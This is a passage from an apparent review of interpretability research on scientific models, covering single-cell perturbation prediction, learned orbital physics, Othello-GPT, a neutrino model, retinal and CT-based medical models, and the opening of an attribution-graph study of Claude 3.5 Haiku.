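Probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit traces cannot extract a mechanism that the model never learned. Training put little pressure on Geneformer and scGPT to learn gene regulation, because co-expression is often enough to predict activity in undisturbed cells. A failed search does not prove that the mechanism is absent, since the method may have missed it. But the prediction tests, which do not depend on any method of reading the network, also suggest that it is absent. These tests take much less work than building an atlas of 80,000 features, so it makes sense to run them first.

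Posner and colleagues cite both the attention study and the benchmark to argue that training itself must encourage explanatory structure. The benchmark supports a more modest change, training on different data. Only a linear model pretrained on perturbations in another cell line consistently beat all the other methods. Pretraining on unperturbed cells helped only slightly.

Newer models do learn from perturbations. One of them, STATE, combines an encoder, which summarises undisturbed cells, with a decoder trained on knockdowns. *CellMSA* (2026) reports more accurate predictions than with STATE's own encoder, in a test with 100 perturbed genes and four cell lines. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction*, combined STATE's decoder with three encoders and compared each combination with a linear model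 that received the same inputs. The scores are average correlations between predicted and measured changes, for all the test knockdowns and for those whose effects were unlike any in the training data:

| Encoder | Decoder, all | Linear model, all | Decoder, unlike training | Linear model, unlike training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STATE's own | 0.374 | 0.377 | 0.093 | 0.148 |
| scGPT | 0.337 | 0.367 | 0.071 | 0.140 |
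| Tahoe-x1 | 0.438 | 0.398 | 0.140 | 0.159 |

A baseline that always predicts the average training response scored 0.257 on all the knockdowns. The newer models do better, but most of their advantage disappears when the response is unfamiliar, where the baseline scored 0.073.

To find out why, Zhang and colleagues looked inside the decoder. Its first attention layer adds nearly the same vector to every cell, and the direction of that vector determines which response the later layers predict. The researchers could restrict this layer's output to between 4 and 32 directions, estimated from the training knockdowns, without losing accuracy. The decoder therefore predicts an effect well when it resembles one from training. The effect of knocking down RPL6, a gene for part of the ribosome, is easy to predict because the training data include other ribosomal genes. The training data include no similar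 genes for SNAPC5, and the decoder predicted its effect poorly with all three encoders.

This explanation concerns the model and reveals no new gene regulation, but it has a practical use. Zhang and colleagues measured how far each predicted response was from the nearest response in the training data. Predictions closer to a known response were usually more accurate (average rank correlation 0.81). A biologist can calculate this distance before running an experiment and use it to decide whether to rely on the prediction. The predictions judged reliable will mostly be for genes whose effects resemble something already measured.

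## Orbits, fluids and neutrinos: checking models against known physics

Nobody has a complete list of which genes regulate which, so when a search inside a single-cell model fails, the model, the method or the reference database may be at fault. Physics offers a cleaner test. Physicists know the law behind planetary orbits and can simulate as many orbits as they need, so they can check whether a network that predicts orbits has learned that law.

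### Recovering Newton's law of gravitation

The clearest success came from a network with much of classical mechanics built in. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) trained the network on 30 years of orbital data from a NASA database, sampled every half hour, for 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons). They kept another three years of data for testing.

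They used a graph network, which represents a system as points joined by lines. Here each body is a point, and a line joins every pair. The network predicts the bodies' accelerations in four steps:

1. For each pair, a small neural network receives the distance and direction between the two bodies, plus one adjustable number for each body. It outputs three numbers that play the role of a force.
2. The second body receives the same force in the opposite direction.
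3. Each body's forces are added up.
4. Dividing the total by the body's own number gives its acceleration.

Step 2 is Newton's third law and step 4 is his second law, F = ma, so each body's number acts as its mass. The design also assumes that only relative positions matter, and the researchers randomly rotated the data during training so that the network would not favour any direction. *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019) had already pointed out that the parts of a graph network can correspond to forces and their sum. Training still had to find how the force depends on distance and mass, as well as the masses themselves relative to the Sun's, which was fixed at 1.

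After training, the small network computes forces, but no one can read a law from its weights. To turn the network into a formula, Lemos and colleagues used symbolic regression. Ordinary regression finds the best constants for an equation whose form a person has chosen, while symbolic regression searches for the form as well. The computer builds formulas from variables, constants and a few operations, keeps the better ones, alters them and repeats the process.

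Suppose that the small network gives forces of 36, 9 and 4 at distances of 1, 2 and 3. Some candidate formulas are:

| Formula | Number of symbols | Best constants | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 1 | c = 16.3 | 593 |
| c / r | 3 | c = 30.7 | 107 |
| c / (r × r) | 5 | c = 36 | 0 |
| c / (r × r) + d | 7 | c = 36, d = 0 | 0 |

The third formula is the best choice, because the fourth is longer and fits no better. Lemos and colleagues' program, PySR, scores each formula by weighing its gain in accuracy against its added complexity. They gave it 500 examples of the small network's inputs and outputs and allowed only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The highest-scoring of more than a hundred million candidates was Newton's law, in which the force is proportional to the product of the masses divided by the square of the distance.

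The formula predicted the orbits better than the network it came from, whose predictions drifted from the true orbits after several months. The learned masses had an average error of 9.1%. When the researchers replaced the small network with the formula and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6%. The least accurate masses belonged to bodies that hardly affect the others, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons whose motion would reveal their pull.

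Searching for a formula directly in the orbital data would have taken far longer. The graph network made the search manageable by isolating the force between two bodies, which it could do only because its designers had built in a separate part to represent that force. Lemos and colleagues say they could not have recovered the law without these assumptions. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025), an earlier study used the same general approach on a dark matter simulation and found a previously unknown formula that predicts the concentration of dark matter from the mass of nearby cosmic structures.

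### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a general-purpose transformer would learn Newton's law without such help. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 2.1 million kilometres wide, so that a position became a pair of symbols and an orbit became a sequence of symbols, like text.

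The transformer had 109 million weights and learned to predict the next position. Its r² was above 0.9999 on solar systems not in its training data. At 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets stay where they are.

Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, by describing them as ellipses. Newton's theory explained the ellipses and applied to many other problems. To find out whether the transformer had got beyond Kepler, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it, which means that they trained it further on small amounts of new data, and looked at how it generalised. They call their test an inductive-bias probe. Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to generalise in one way when the data allow several. The test has five steps:

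1. Choose the quantities that a model should rely on if it has learned the theory. For Newtonian mechanics, these are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which together make up the state.
2. Create 100 small data sets of 100 examples each. In every data set, the answers are a different weighted sum of the quantities in the state.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each data set.
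4. Give all the copies the same new inputs, and measure how similar their predictions are for each pair of inputs.
5. Repeat the procedure with an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state directly, and compare the results.

If two inputs have almost the same state, any weighted sum of the state's quantities will be almost the same for both. A copy that relies on the state should therefore make similar predictions for both, as the oracle does. The transformer's copies often made different predictions for very similar states and similar predictions for very different ones.

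Despite its name, this test has little in common with the probes in earlier sections. It changes the model's weights, so the model is no longer frozen, and it does not read the activations.

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the transformer to output forces. They first gave it 1% of the true forces on the planets of our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then fine-tuned it on about 9,000 simulated systems with one planet each and ran PySR on its predictions for other systems. They did this five times, with a new sample of 1,000 test points each time:

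| Sample | Formula for the force (m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r the distance) |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance at all. When the researchers used an oracle with the same data, PySR found Newton's law every time, so neither the data nor the formula search caused the errors.

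Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from the same test set and the same fine-tuned model, which computes a single function. It seems more likely that no short formula fits this function and that PySR returned a different poor approximation each time, though under either reading the model's predicted forces don't follow Newton's law.

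The result did not depend on planets being much lighter than their sun. A transformer trained on pairs of bodies with more similar masses did about as badly, and PySR's formula for its forces was m₁/eʳ. The researchers also tried three language models that were current in 2025. They gave each model an orbit with ten of its force values, without saying what the values represented, and most of the models' predictions for the remaining points were poor.

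### Othello boards

Vafa and colleagues also used their test on a well-known claim about the board game Othello, in which two players place tiles on an 8 × 8 board and turn over each other's tiles. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts the original 2023 experiment, in which Li and colleagues trained a model called Othello-GPT to predict the next move from game transcripts. The model never saw a board or the rules, but nearly all its moves were legal, and Li and colleagues found that its activations represented the current position of the tiles. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the experiment to seven language models. They report up to 99% accuracy recovering the board layout, and regard this as much stronger evidence than the earlier studies provided.

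If researchers can read the board from a model's activations, the activations contain that information. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a model relies on it when learning something new. They randomly assigned each board a label of 0 or 1 and fine-tuned copies of the model to predict the labels from sequences of moves. If a copy relies on the board, it should always make the same prediction for two sequences that lead to the same board. Because the labels are random, its predictions for sequences that lead to different boards should match only about half the time.

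Both scores run from 0 for an uninformative model to 1 for a perfect one. A transformer trained on 20 million games scored 0.70 for identical boards and 0.62 for different boards, although its preferred move was legal 99.9% of the time. A transformer with random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84 after the same fine-tuning, so training on games had not improved either score. The test was hard because its 210 ten-move openings all used the same moves in different orders.

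The game-trained transformer confused two boards more often if they allowed the same next moves. It scored 0.46 on such pairs and 0.63 on pairs with different legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned another type of model to output the whole board, the board it produced often had some wrong tiles but still allowed the right set of legal moves. This makes sense because a model trained only to predict legal moves can ignore any part of the board that does not affect them.

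The transformer did learn a good deal about the board from training on games. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to predict which colour had more tiles, it was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for a transformer that started from random weights. A model can therefore contain useful information about the board even if a copy fine-tuned on 100 examples of a different task does not generalise based on that information.

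### Fewer bins and a shorter memory

Two groups have since challenged the conclusion about orbits. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure to Vafa and colleagues' training setup. The first problem is that a transformer starts out with no information about which bins are neighbours, just as the networks in the modular addition experiments had to learn that 57 comes after 56. Liu and colleagues fitted linear probes to the embeddings of the published orbit model and recovered the coordinates with an r² of only about 0.86. In those embeddings, a circular orbit broke up into four blurred clouds. Gravity depends on distance, which is difficult to compute from such an inaccurate representation of position.

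They studied the problem in a simpler setting, with points that swing back and forth along a line. For V bins and D training positions, the quality of the map followed the formula

1 − r² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

so halving the number of bins removes about 60% of the unexplained variance, and doubling the data removes about 55%. At the scale of the original experiment, more data helped less and less, while reducing the bins from 7,000 to 128 improved the map dramatically.

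Another solution is to give the transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins. Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked less well. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to small errors that build up from step to step until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off. When they added random noise to the positions during training, the transformer became more robust to its own errors and predicted orbits better than the best version with bins.

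Even then, it had not learned Newton's solution. The remaining factor was the context length, the number of past positions that the transformer can use. Liu and colleagues fitted linear probes for the gravitational force and for the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse, with these r² values:

| Context length | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

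With a long history, the transformer seems to work like Kepler, fitting an ellipse to the past positions and continuing it. With only two positions, it seems to work like Newton. A planet with no force on it would continue in a straight line at the same speed, and gravity pulls it away from that line. For short time steps,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

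To predict the next position from the last two, the network therefore has to compute something close to the acceleration, which for a given planet is proportional to the force.

This also makes the high score for the force less surprising. The acceleration is roughly the difference between the predicted position and the straight-line one, and a linear probe can calculate that difference if the activations contain the positions. Vafa and colleagues varied the mass of the star, but all the orbits in these simulations had the same central mass, so the networks learned at most how gravity depends on distance, not on mass.

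The transformers with longer contexts predicted orbits more accurately, so anyone selecting for accuracy would have chosen the Keplerian one. Physicists know that two positions are enough because they already know that Newton's law determines acceleration. In a new field, researchers would have to try several context lengths without knowing which resulting model was closest to the mechanism. Still, the ellipse that the Keplerian transformer learned is a true and useful description of an orbit, and astronomers had it before they had a theory of gravity.

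These results fit Posner and colleagues' view that training has to encourage explanatory structure. But the change that brought out the force was small and did not require the detailed mechanics that Lemos and colleagues had built in.

### Did fine-tuning hide the physics?

The other challenge comes from *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026), which argues that the test's fine-tuning damages the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. Internò and colleagues repeated the orbit experiment but kept the model frozen and trained only a linear probe on its activations. They used symbolic regression to turn the probe's output into a formula, and tested the results on systems with parameters outside the training range. They report that this recovers the inverse-square dependence of gravity with correlations above 0.90, whereas the correlation could fall to about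 0.05 with methods that change the model.

They also found that, during fine-tuning, activations in the deeper layers lost information about quantities that vary along an orbit, such as speed and distance, and the layers came to rely on constants such as mass. This fits the formulas Vafa and colleagues obtained, since the three without a distance all contain a mass.

The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A correlation of 0.90 corresponds to an r² of 0.81, and Liu and colleagues treated even an r² of 0.9 as only a partial representation of force. The tests also measure different things. Vafa and colleagues measured how a model generalises after fine-tuning, which matters to someone who wants to adapt it to new problems. The objection to fine-tuning is sound when the goal is to learn what a frozen model contains.

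Internò and colleagues also applied their method to networks that predict how simulated fluids move. For a turbulent layer of gas, they trained a probe to estimate the energy at each point and summed the estimates to get the total internal energy. Symbolic regression gave an energy of 1.48 times the pressure, close to the correct factor of 1.5. However, pressure is one of the network's inputs, so the network may just be passing it on. A probe on the raw inputs did worse, with a correlation of 0.32 compared with 0.83, but the two results aren't directly comparable because the raw-input probe received the entire field at once instead of summing local estimates.

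The networks predicted a simulated supernova badly, and the linear probes also failed to recover its energy. Full fine-tuning still reduced the average error in the energy to about 18%. Fine-tuning can therefore also overstate what a model had learned beforehand, because the model learns the answer during the test.

A linear probe that accurately recovers a quantity from a frozen model does not show that the network uses it. In *LAWFUL*, Chen, Parker and Arora (2026) propose a way to test this for physical laws. Their example is a transformer that links recordings of human movement to radar signals. By the Doppler law, someone moving towards a radar at speed v shifts the frequency of the reflected signal by 2v/λ, where λ is the wavelength. At 1.5 metres per second and a wavelength of one centimetre, the shift is 300 hertz. Neither the speed nor the shift appears in the training data. The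 framework measures whether changes inside the network have the effects the law predicts, and over what range of values.

### Features in a neutrino model

Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, tested both presence and use in PolarBERT, a model that processes data from IceCube. IceCube is a neutrino detector made of light sensors frozen into the Antarctic ice. When a neutrino interacts in or near the detector, the resulting particles produce faint flashes of light, and physicists use their pattern to work out where the neutrino came from. PolarBERT's developers first trained it to predict hidden sensors and the total amount of light, then fine-tuned it to predict the neutrino's direction.

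The model summarises each event in 256 numbers, and a small network, the direction head, calculates the direction from them. The researchers trained an SAE with 1,024 features on these summaries, using simulated events whose true direction was known. The SAE lost very little information. Replacing the summaries with its reconstructions changed the predicted direction by 0.65 degrees on average, compared with 56 degrees when every event received the same average summary.

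A feature had to pass a sequence of tests:

1. It had to be associated with a physical property in one set of events and again in a separate set.
2. The association had to remain when the researchers compared only events that were alike in brightness, number of light pulses and direction.
3. To count as causal, it had to change the output of a particular head when the researchers removed or altered it, and by more than comparable features did.

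Only three of the final layer's 1,024 features passed the first two tests. The strongest was active on events with a lot of light and little noise. Its activation was higher for such an event than for a dim, noisy one 91% of the time, or 79% after matching for the other properties. A second feature also responded to clean events, and the third to events dominated by the kind of pulse most often caused by noise. When the researchers added such pulses to the input, the third feature became more active and the first became less active, as expected.

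They also trained three more SAEs with different random starting weights. A counterpart of the bright-event feature appeared in all three and met all the criteria in two. The noise feature met the criteria only in the original SAE, so its label is less certain.

None of the three features mattered to the direction head. Removing the bright-event feature changed the error in the predicted direction by 0.03 degrees, compared with 0.02 for removing unrelated features. Giving noisy events the feature values of clean ones had no effect either. The direction head did depend on a fourth feature, loosely related to brightness, but both raising and lowering it made the predictions worse. This feature seems to keep the summary within its normal range rather than convey brightness to the head. The researchers also looked for the direction in summary space to which the head is most sensitive, and it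 did not correspond to any physical quantity they tested.

They then trained a second head on the same frozen summaries to predict the size of the error in the direction. This uncertainty head did use the features. Removing the bright-event feature raised the predicted error by about 36%, and the effect appeared with all four SAEs. Physicists would expect this, because a dim, noisy event is harder to reconstruct. The result also shows that "the model doesn't use this feature" is an incomplete claim unless it specifies the output.

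The uncertainty head is useful for filtering events. The median error in direction was 51.3 degrees for all events. Keeping only the brightest fifth reduced it to 20.2 degrees, and keeping the fifth with the lowest predicted error reduced it to 3.2 degrees. But a linear probe trained on the full summaries reached 3.4 degrees, so the physicists could have built a good filter without an SAE. The SAE gave them the idea for the uncertainty head and a partial explanation of how it works.

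The study also bears on the dispute about fine-tuning. A linear probe could read the total light from PolarBERT's summaries with an r² of 0.997 before the model was fine-tuned to predict direction, and 0.960 afterwards. Fine-tuning degraded information that the new task did not need, though far less than in the orbit experiment.

An SAE for a single layer can also miss a great deal. The final layer's SAE had no feature for an event's depth in the ice, but an SAE for the second layer had a very clear one. Linear probes could partly read an event's shape from the final layer, although no single SAE feature represented it. Some features varied with the neutrino's direction, which the SAE was not trained to find, but none passed the second test. Every feature that passed corresponded to an event property that physicists had already defined.

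## Medicine: disease signals found inside clinical models

Neural networks have found information in medical images that experts did not know was there. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, from 284,335 patients. From the photographs alone, the networks could estimate age to within about 3.3 years on average and tell patients' sex with an AUC of 0.97, meaning they ranked a randomly chosen man and woman correctly 97% of the time (guessing would give 50%). They were less reliable at predicting who smoked and who would have a serious cardiovascular event within five years.

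### What the networks saw in the eye

The heart prediction was less of a discovery than it seemed. In the test group, 105 of 11,835 patients had an event, and the AUCs were:

| Used to predict an event | AUC |
|---|---|
| Age alone | 0.66 |
| The photograph | 0.70 |
| Age, blood pressure, body mass index, sex and smoking | 0.72 |
| These five and the photograph | 0.73 |

The photograph does about as well as the five risk factors but adds almost nothing to them, so the network may mostly be detecting age and blood pressure from the eye. Gerrits, Elen and colleagues (2020) examined this possibility with images from 3,000 people in Qatar in *Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors*, and found that age and sex did affect the predictions.

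The sex prediction was harder to explain. To find which parts of the image the networks used, Poplin and colleagues trained separate, smaller networks that produce heatmaps of the regions they rely on. Three ophthalmologists judged 100 heatmaps for each prediction without knowing what the networks were predicting. For sex, the heatmaps highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, in 78% of cases and the blood vessels in 71%. They don't show what differs between the sexes in those regions. They also came from weaker networks than the ones that made the accurate predictions, which may have relied on other regions.

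Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, pointed out that nobody had replicated the result. Two studies did so the following year. *Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning* reports an AUC of 0.94, with the best results from photographs centred on the optic disc. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, reached an AUC of 0.93, and an accuracy of 78.6% on photographs from another source. Accuracy was 85.4% in healthy eyes but 69.4% in eyes with disease of the fovea, the spot of sharpest vision, which suggests that the network also uses the fovea. *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023) reviews later work that supports a role for both locations. One group used a network designed to be interpretable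 and found that the optic disc mostly provided evidence for men, and the macula, the area around the fovea, for women.

According to the same review, one team compared many retinal features that people can measure and found significant differences between the sexes in the vessels, the optic disc and the area around it. Together, these differences identified a patient's sex 77.9% of the time. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues used networks to find new retinal features and taught them to 26 ophthalmologists. Before the training, the ophthalmologists did no better than chance or than 31 people with no expertise. Afterwards, their performance was 2.63 standard deviations higher, a very large effect. These features were explicit enough to teach directly, whereas the grandmasters had to infer AlphaZero's concepts from examples.

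Researchers still cannot fully explain how models predict sex from fundus photographs. As late as March 2026, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* described the specific features behind the prediction as elusive. Doctors do not need a photograph to learn a patient's sex, but sex is a good test case because its labels are almost always right and are much more certain than labels for disease.

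### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

Blood contains short fragments of DNA from dead cells. The company Prima Mente trained Pleiades, a foundation model with 7 billion weights, on these fragments and on DNA taken directly from cells. The data included methylation, chemical marks on DNA that affect which genes are active. Prima Mente then trained a classifier on the model's activations to detect Alzheimer's disease, using blood samples from 81 people in an Oxford University study. About half of them had the disease.

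Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published in January 2026, describes how the classifier works. Probes accurately predicted a fragment's length and methylation from the last layer of Pleiades, but predicted its position in the genome less accurately. To find out what information the classifier uses, Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and estimated how much each feature influenced the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. The team had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier research had linked it to Alzheimer's.

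Fragment length can reflect how a cell packaged its DNA, which is wound around protein spools called nucleosomes. The DNA around one spool is about 147 letters long, or 167 with the stretch that links it to the next. Shorter fragments may come from cells whose DNA packaging has broken down. When Goodfire plotted Pleiades's activations for many fragments, they formed a U-shaped curve ordered by length. Goodfire interpreted the bends as a sign that Pleiades represents these nucleosome-related lengths in more detail. That evidence is weak because the report contradicts itself on whether the curve bends least or most at 167.

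The team then built a classifier without Pleiades. They calculated seven statistics of fragment length, such as the average, in 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate measurements. To find the reliable ones, they drew 100 random samples from the 81 people and kept the 11 measurements that the selection procedure chose in at least 90 of them. A weighted sum of these 11 measurements gives the prediction. For comparison, the team built similar classifiers from methylation and from estimates of which cell types the fragments came from. They tested all of them on 25 people from a separate study called OPTIMA:

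| Measurements | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell type | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Goodfire concludes that fragment length generalises better than the other two. With only 25 people, the intervals overlap so much that the difference could be due to chance. The combined classifier did no better than guessing on patients with Parkinson's disease (0.51), which is some evidence that the signal isn't common to all brain diseases.

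All of these results come from the companies themselves. Goodfire calls the work an early proof of concept and says tests on larger groups are under way. Other researchers have used fragment length to detect cancer, but no independent group appears to have confirmed the signal for Alzheimer's. The trade publication GEN reported that Pleiades detected early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's with a success rate of 89%, or 97% when combined with protein markers. Those figures are for the full model and do not show that fragment length is responsible.

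Goodfire also acknowledges that fragment length might predict the disease only because it reflects how the data were collected. For example, if a clinic stored patients' blood longer than healthy volunteers' blood, and storage changed the fragments, a classifier could learn to detect storage time.

### How a scanner can predict a disease

A confounder is a factor that affects both the predictor and the outcome, so that the two are associated even if neither causes the other. Imagine a hospital with two CT scanners, one in the emergency department and one in an outpatient clinic. Each has scanned 1,000 patients, and some of them later develop kidney failure:

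| | Emergency scanner | Clinic scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill patients | 160 of 800 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Other patients | 10 of 200 (5%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
| All patients | 170 of 1,000 (17%) | 80 of 1,000 (8%) |

Kidney failure is about twice as common after a scan on the emergency scanner as after one on the clinic's. The odds (patients with the disease divided by patients without it) are 170/830 = 0.205 for the emergency scanner and 80/920 = 0.087 for the clinic's, so the odds ratio is 2.36. But among equally ill patients, the odds ratio is 1, meaning the choice of scanner makes no difference. Severe illness is the confounder, because it sends people to the emergency department and also damages their kidneys.

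A network trained on these scans might learn to recognise the emergency scanner by the grain of its images. A sparse autoencoder could then find a feature that predicts kidney failure without measuring anything about the kidneys, because sicker patients are sent to that scanner. The feature would help forecast kidney failure at this hospital, but replacing the scanner would not protect anyone. Researchers can compare equally ill patients across scanners only if the records show how ill they were.

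Testing the feature at a second hospital may help. If that hospital uses one scanner for everyone, the association disappears. But if it also scans its sickest patients on a separate machine, and that machine produces images similar to those from the first hospital's, the association replicates even though the scanner has no effect on kidneys. Replication can rule out chance and quirks of one hospital, but not a confounder that the hospitals share.

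### Glyph: thousands of associations tested at several hospitals

In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used both adjustment and replication on a large scale. They began with 20,391 abdominal CT scans from 14,652 patients at Stanford's main hospital, along with the radiologists' reports and laboratory results from the year before each scan. Three frozen models, one for each type of data, turned each scan, report and laboratory history into a list of 768 to 4,096 numbers.

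The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on each model's output. Each autoencoder describes a patient's data with at most 40 active features. Training also required the first 128 features to reconstruct the output roughly on their own, and progressively larger groups to reconstruct it better, which encourages the autoencoder to learn both broad and narrow concepts. The autoencoders produced 4,285 usable features: 3,315 from reports, 343 from scans and 627 from laboratory results.

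A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, named the features, as Claude had done for the protein features. For each one, it compared 20 patients in whom the feature was highly active with 20 in whom it was absent or nearly absent, and described the difference. It then had to use the description to sort 40 new patients, half of whom had the feature.

A feature counted as interpretable if Gemini classified at least 30 of 40 patients (75%) correctly. Guessing would get 20 right on average and would reach 30 less than once in 500 tries. The researchers chose 75% because earlier work on radiology features had used a similar threshold. Among report features that predicted disease, 88.6% passed with other patients from the same hospital. At two outside sites, 76.6% and 86.7% of the descriptions passed.

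A name can pass even if Gemini misclassifies a quarter of the patients, so some names may be imprecise. The test also compares patients in whom a feature is strong with patients in whom it is absent, so an overly broad name, such as "serious liver disease" for one particular liver condition, might pass. Features from reports are the easiest to name because radiologists have already put the findings into words. Only 52.5% of the features from scans passed when Gemini judged them using the matching reports.

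Holland and colleagues next looked for features that predicted a first diagnosis one to four years after the scan. They tested 141 diseases that the models' outputs predicted well, which gave 604,185 pairs of features and diseases. At the usual 5% threshold, about 30,000 pairs would pass by chance, so they divided the threshold by the number of pairs. Under this much stricter rule, 397 features had a total of 4,463 associations with higher risk. They tested these associations on three other groups of patients without retraining anything:

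| Patients | Number | Associations replicated |
|---|---|---|
| Others at the same hospital | 3,667 | 69.3% |
| A community hospital | 17,224 | 74.3% |
| Four Mayo Clinic hospitals in another state | 6,085 | 54.7% |

The community hospital's rate was probably higher because it had more patients, which makes weak associations easier to detect. At the Mayo Clinic, the researchers tested only features from scans and reports, because few patients there had laboratory results.

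One feature represents cirrhosis (severe scarring of the liver) and the swollen veins that often come with it. When this feature was one standard deviation higher, the odds of later liver cancer were 2.45 times as high in the original group and 2.55, 1.73 and 1.64 times as high in the other three. Doctors already knew of this link, which makes it a useful check on the method.

A failure to replicate is harder to interpret. A feature for metastatic cancer had 32 associations with later disease. About 80% of them replicated at the first two sites, but none did at the Mayo Clinic. Holland and colleagues suspect that doctors there record diagnoses differently. Recorded diagnoses may also come late, so some features may detect a disease the patient already had when the scan was taken.

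### Adjusting for other illnesses

The researchers then adjusted each association for age, sex, race, body mass index, smoking, alcohol use and up to ten other features that predicted the same disease. Only 1,198 of the 4,463 associations (26.8%) remained significant at the original hospital. The losses were largest for signs of general illness. Fluid in the abdomen, for example, had been associated with 68 diseases, but 54 of those associations were no longer significant. Cirrhosis can cause both the fluid and liver cancer, so the fluid can predict the cancer without causing it, just as the emergency scanner can predict disease without causing it.

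The result depends on which features the adjustment includes. Holland and colleagues left out any feature whose correlation with the tested feature was 0.35 or more, to avoid adjusting for the same finding twice or for one of its consequences. They chose this limit by inspection and report that the results were sensitive to it. When they tested an enlarged spleen as a predictor of liver cancer, the limit kept underlying liver disease out of the adjustment, and the association remained in all four groups. It weakened when they adjusted for cirrhosis and related findings.

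The study also treated repeated scans of the same patient as independent observations, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. All the patients had needed an abdominal scan, so an association might replicate at every site and still not hold in the general population.

Confounding can hide a real cause as well as suggest a false one. High cholesterol causes heart disease, yet none of the cholesterol features emerged as a major risk marker for it. The researchers suggest that many of the patients were taking statins, which lower both cholesterol and the risk of heart disease.

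Some features may go beyond what doctors usually record. One scan feature was associated with later sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but Gemini could not label it. Radiologists who looked at the scans saw severely swollen, fluid-filled loops of bowel, which the written reports did not consistently mention. Earlier research had linked blocked bowels to infection. To test whether the features add to published knowledge, Holland and colleagues had an AI agent collect 411 risk markers for 21 of the diseases from the medical literature. Adding ten Glyph features per disease to these markers raised the average AUC from 0.749 to 0.774, but did not improve predictions for dementia.

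The feature with the most associations, I87, is still unexplained. It predicted 96 of the 141 diseases, and 52 of these associations remained after the adjustment. When the researchers masked parts of 15 scans, I87's activation fell most when they covered the liver, the spleen, nearby veins and the first part of the small intestine. I87 often occurs in patients who have had their gallbladder removed, but that did not account for its associations. Holland and colleagues think the image model may have learned a sign of disease that radiologists have not recognised. I87 could also be a mixture of several known findings, or reflect an unrecorded confounder.

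## Language models: what text predictors represent

Researchers have mostly studied language models to learn about the models themselves, whereas they study models of patients or proteins mainly to learn about patients or proteins. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program produces a longer answer by repeatedly choosing a token, adding it to the text and running the model again.

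Researchers can also run a frozen language model once on a fixed prompt, such as an unfinished sentence. The model has no tools and no task beyond predicting the next token. Researchers can record and change its activations to find out which intermediate facts it computes, at which layers, and whether its answer depends on them. They usually know the right answer already and learn only how the model reaches it.

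### Tracing one answer

At the AI company Anthropic, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model released in October 2024. One of their prompts was the unfinished sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. To find out, the researchers drew an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that led to one output and their effects on each other. The method has six steps:

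1. Train a stand-in for part of the model. The researchers trained a network called a cross-layer transcoder to reproduce what the model's blocks of neurons compute, using 30 million features of which few are active at once. A sparse autoencoder describes activations, whereas a transcoder replaces the computation that produces them.
2. Run the prompt. The stand-in copies the attention patterns from the original model, and error terms make up for whatever the features fail to reproduce.
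3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. This is possible because the attention patterns and errors are now fixed, so each feature's input is a sum of separate contributions.
4. Delete the features and connections that hardly affect the output.
5. Read the texts on which the remaining features are active, label the features and group those with related meanings.
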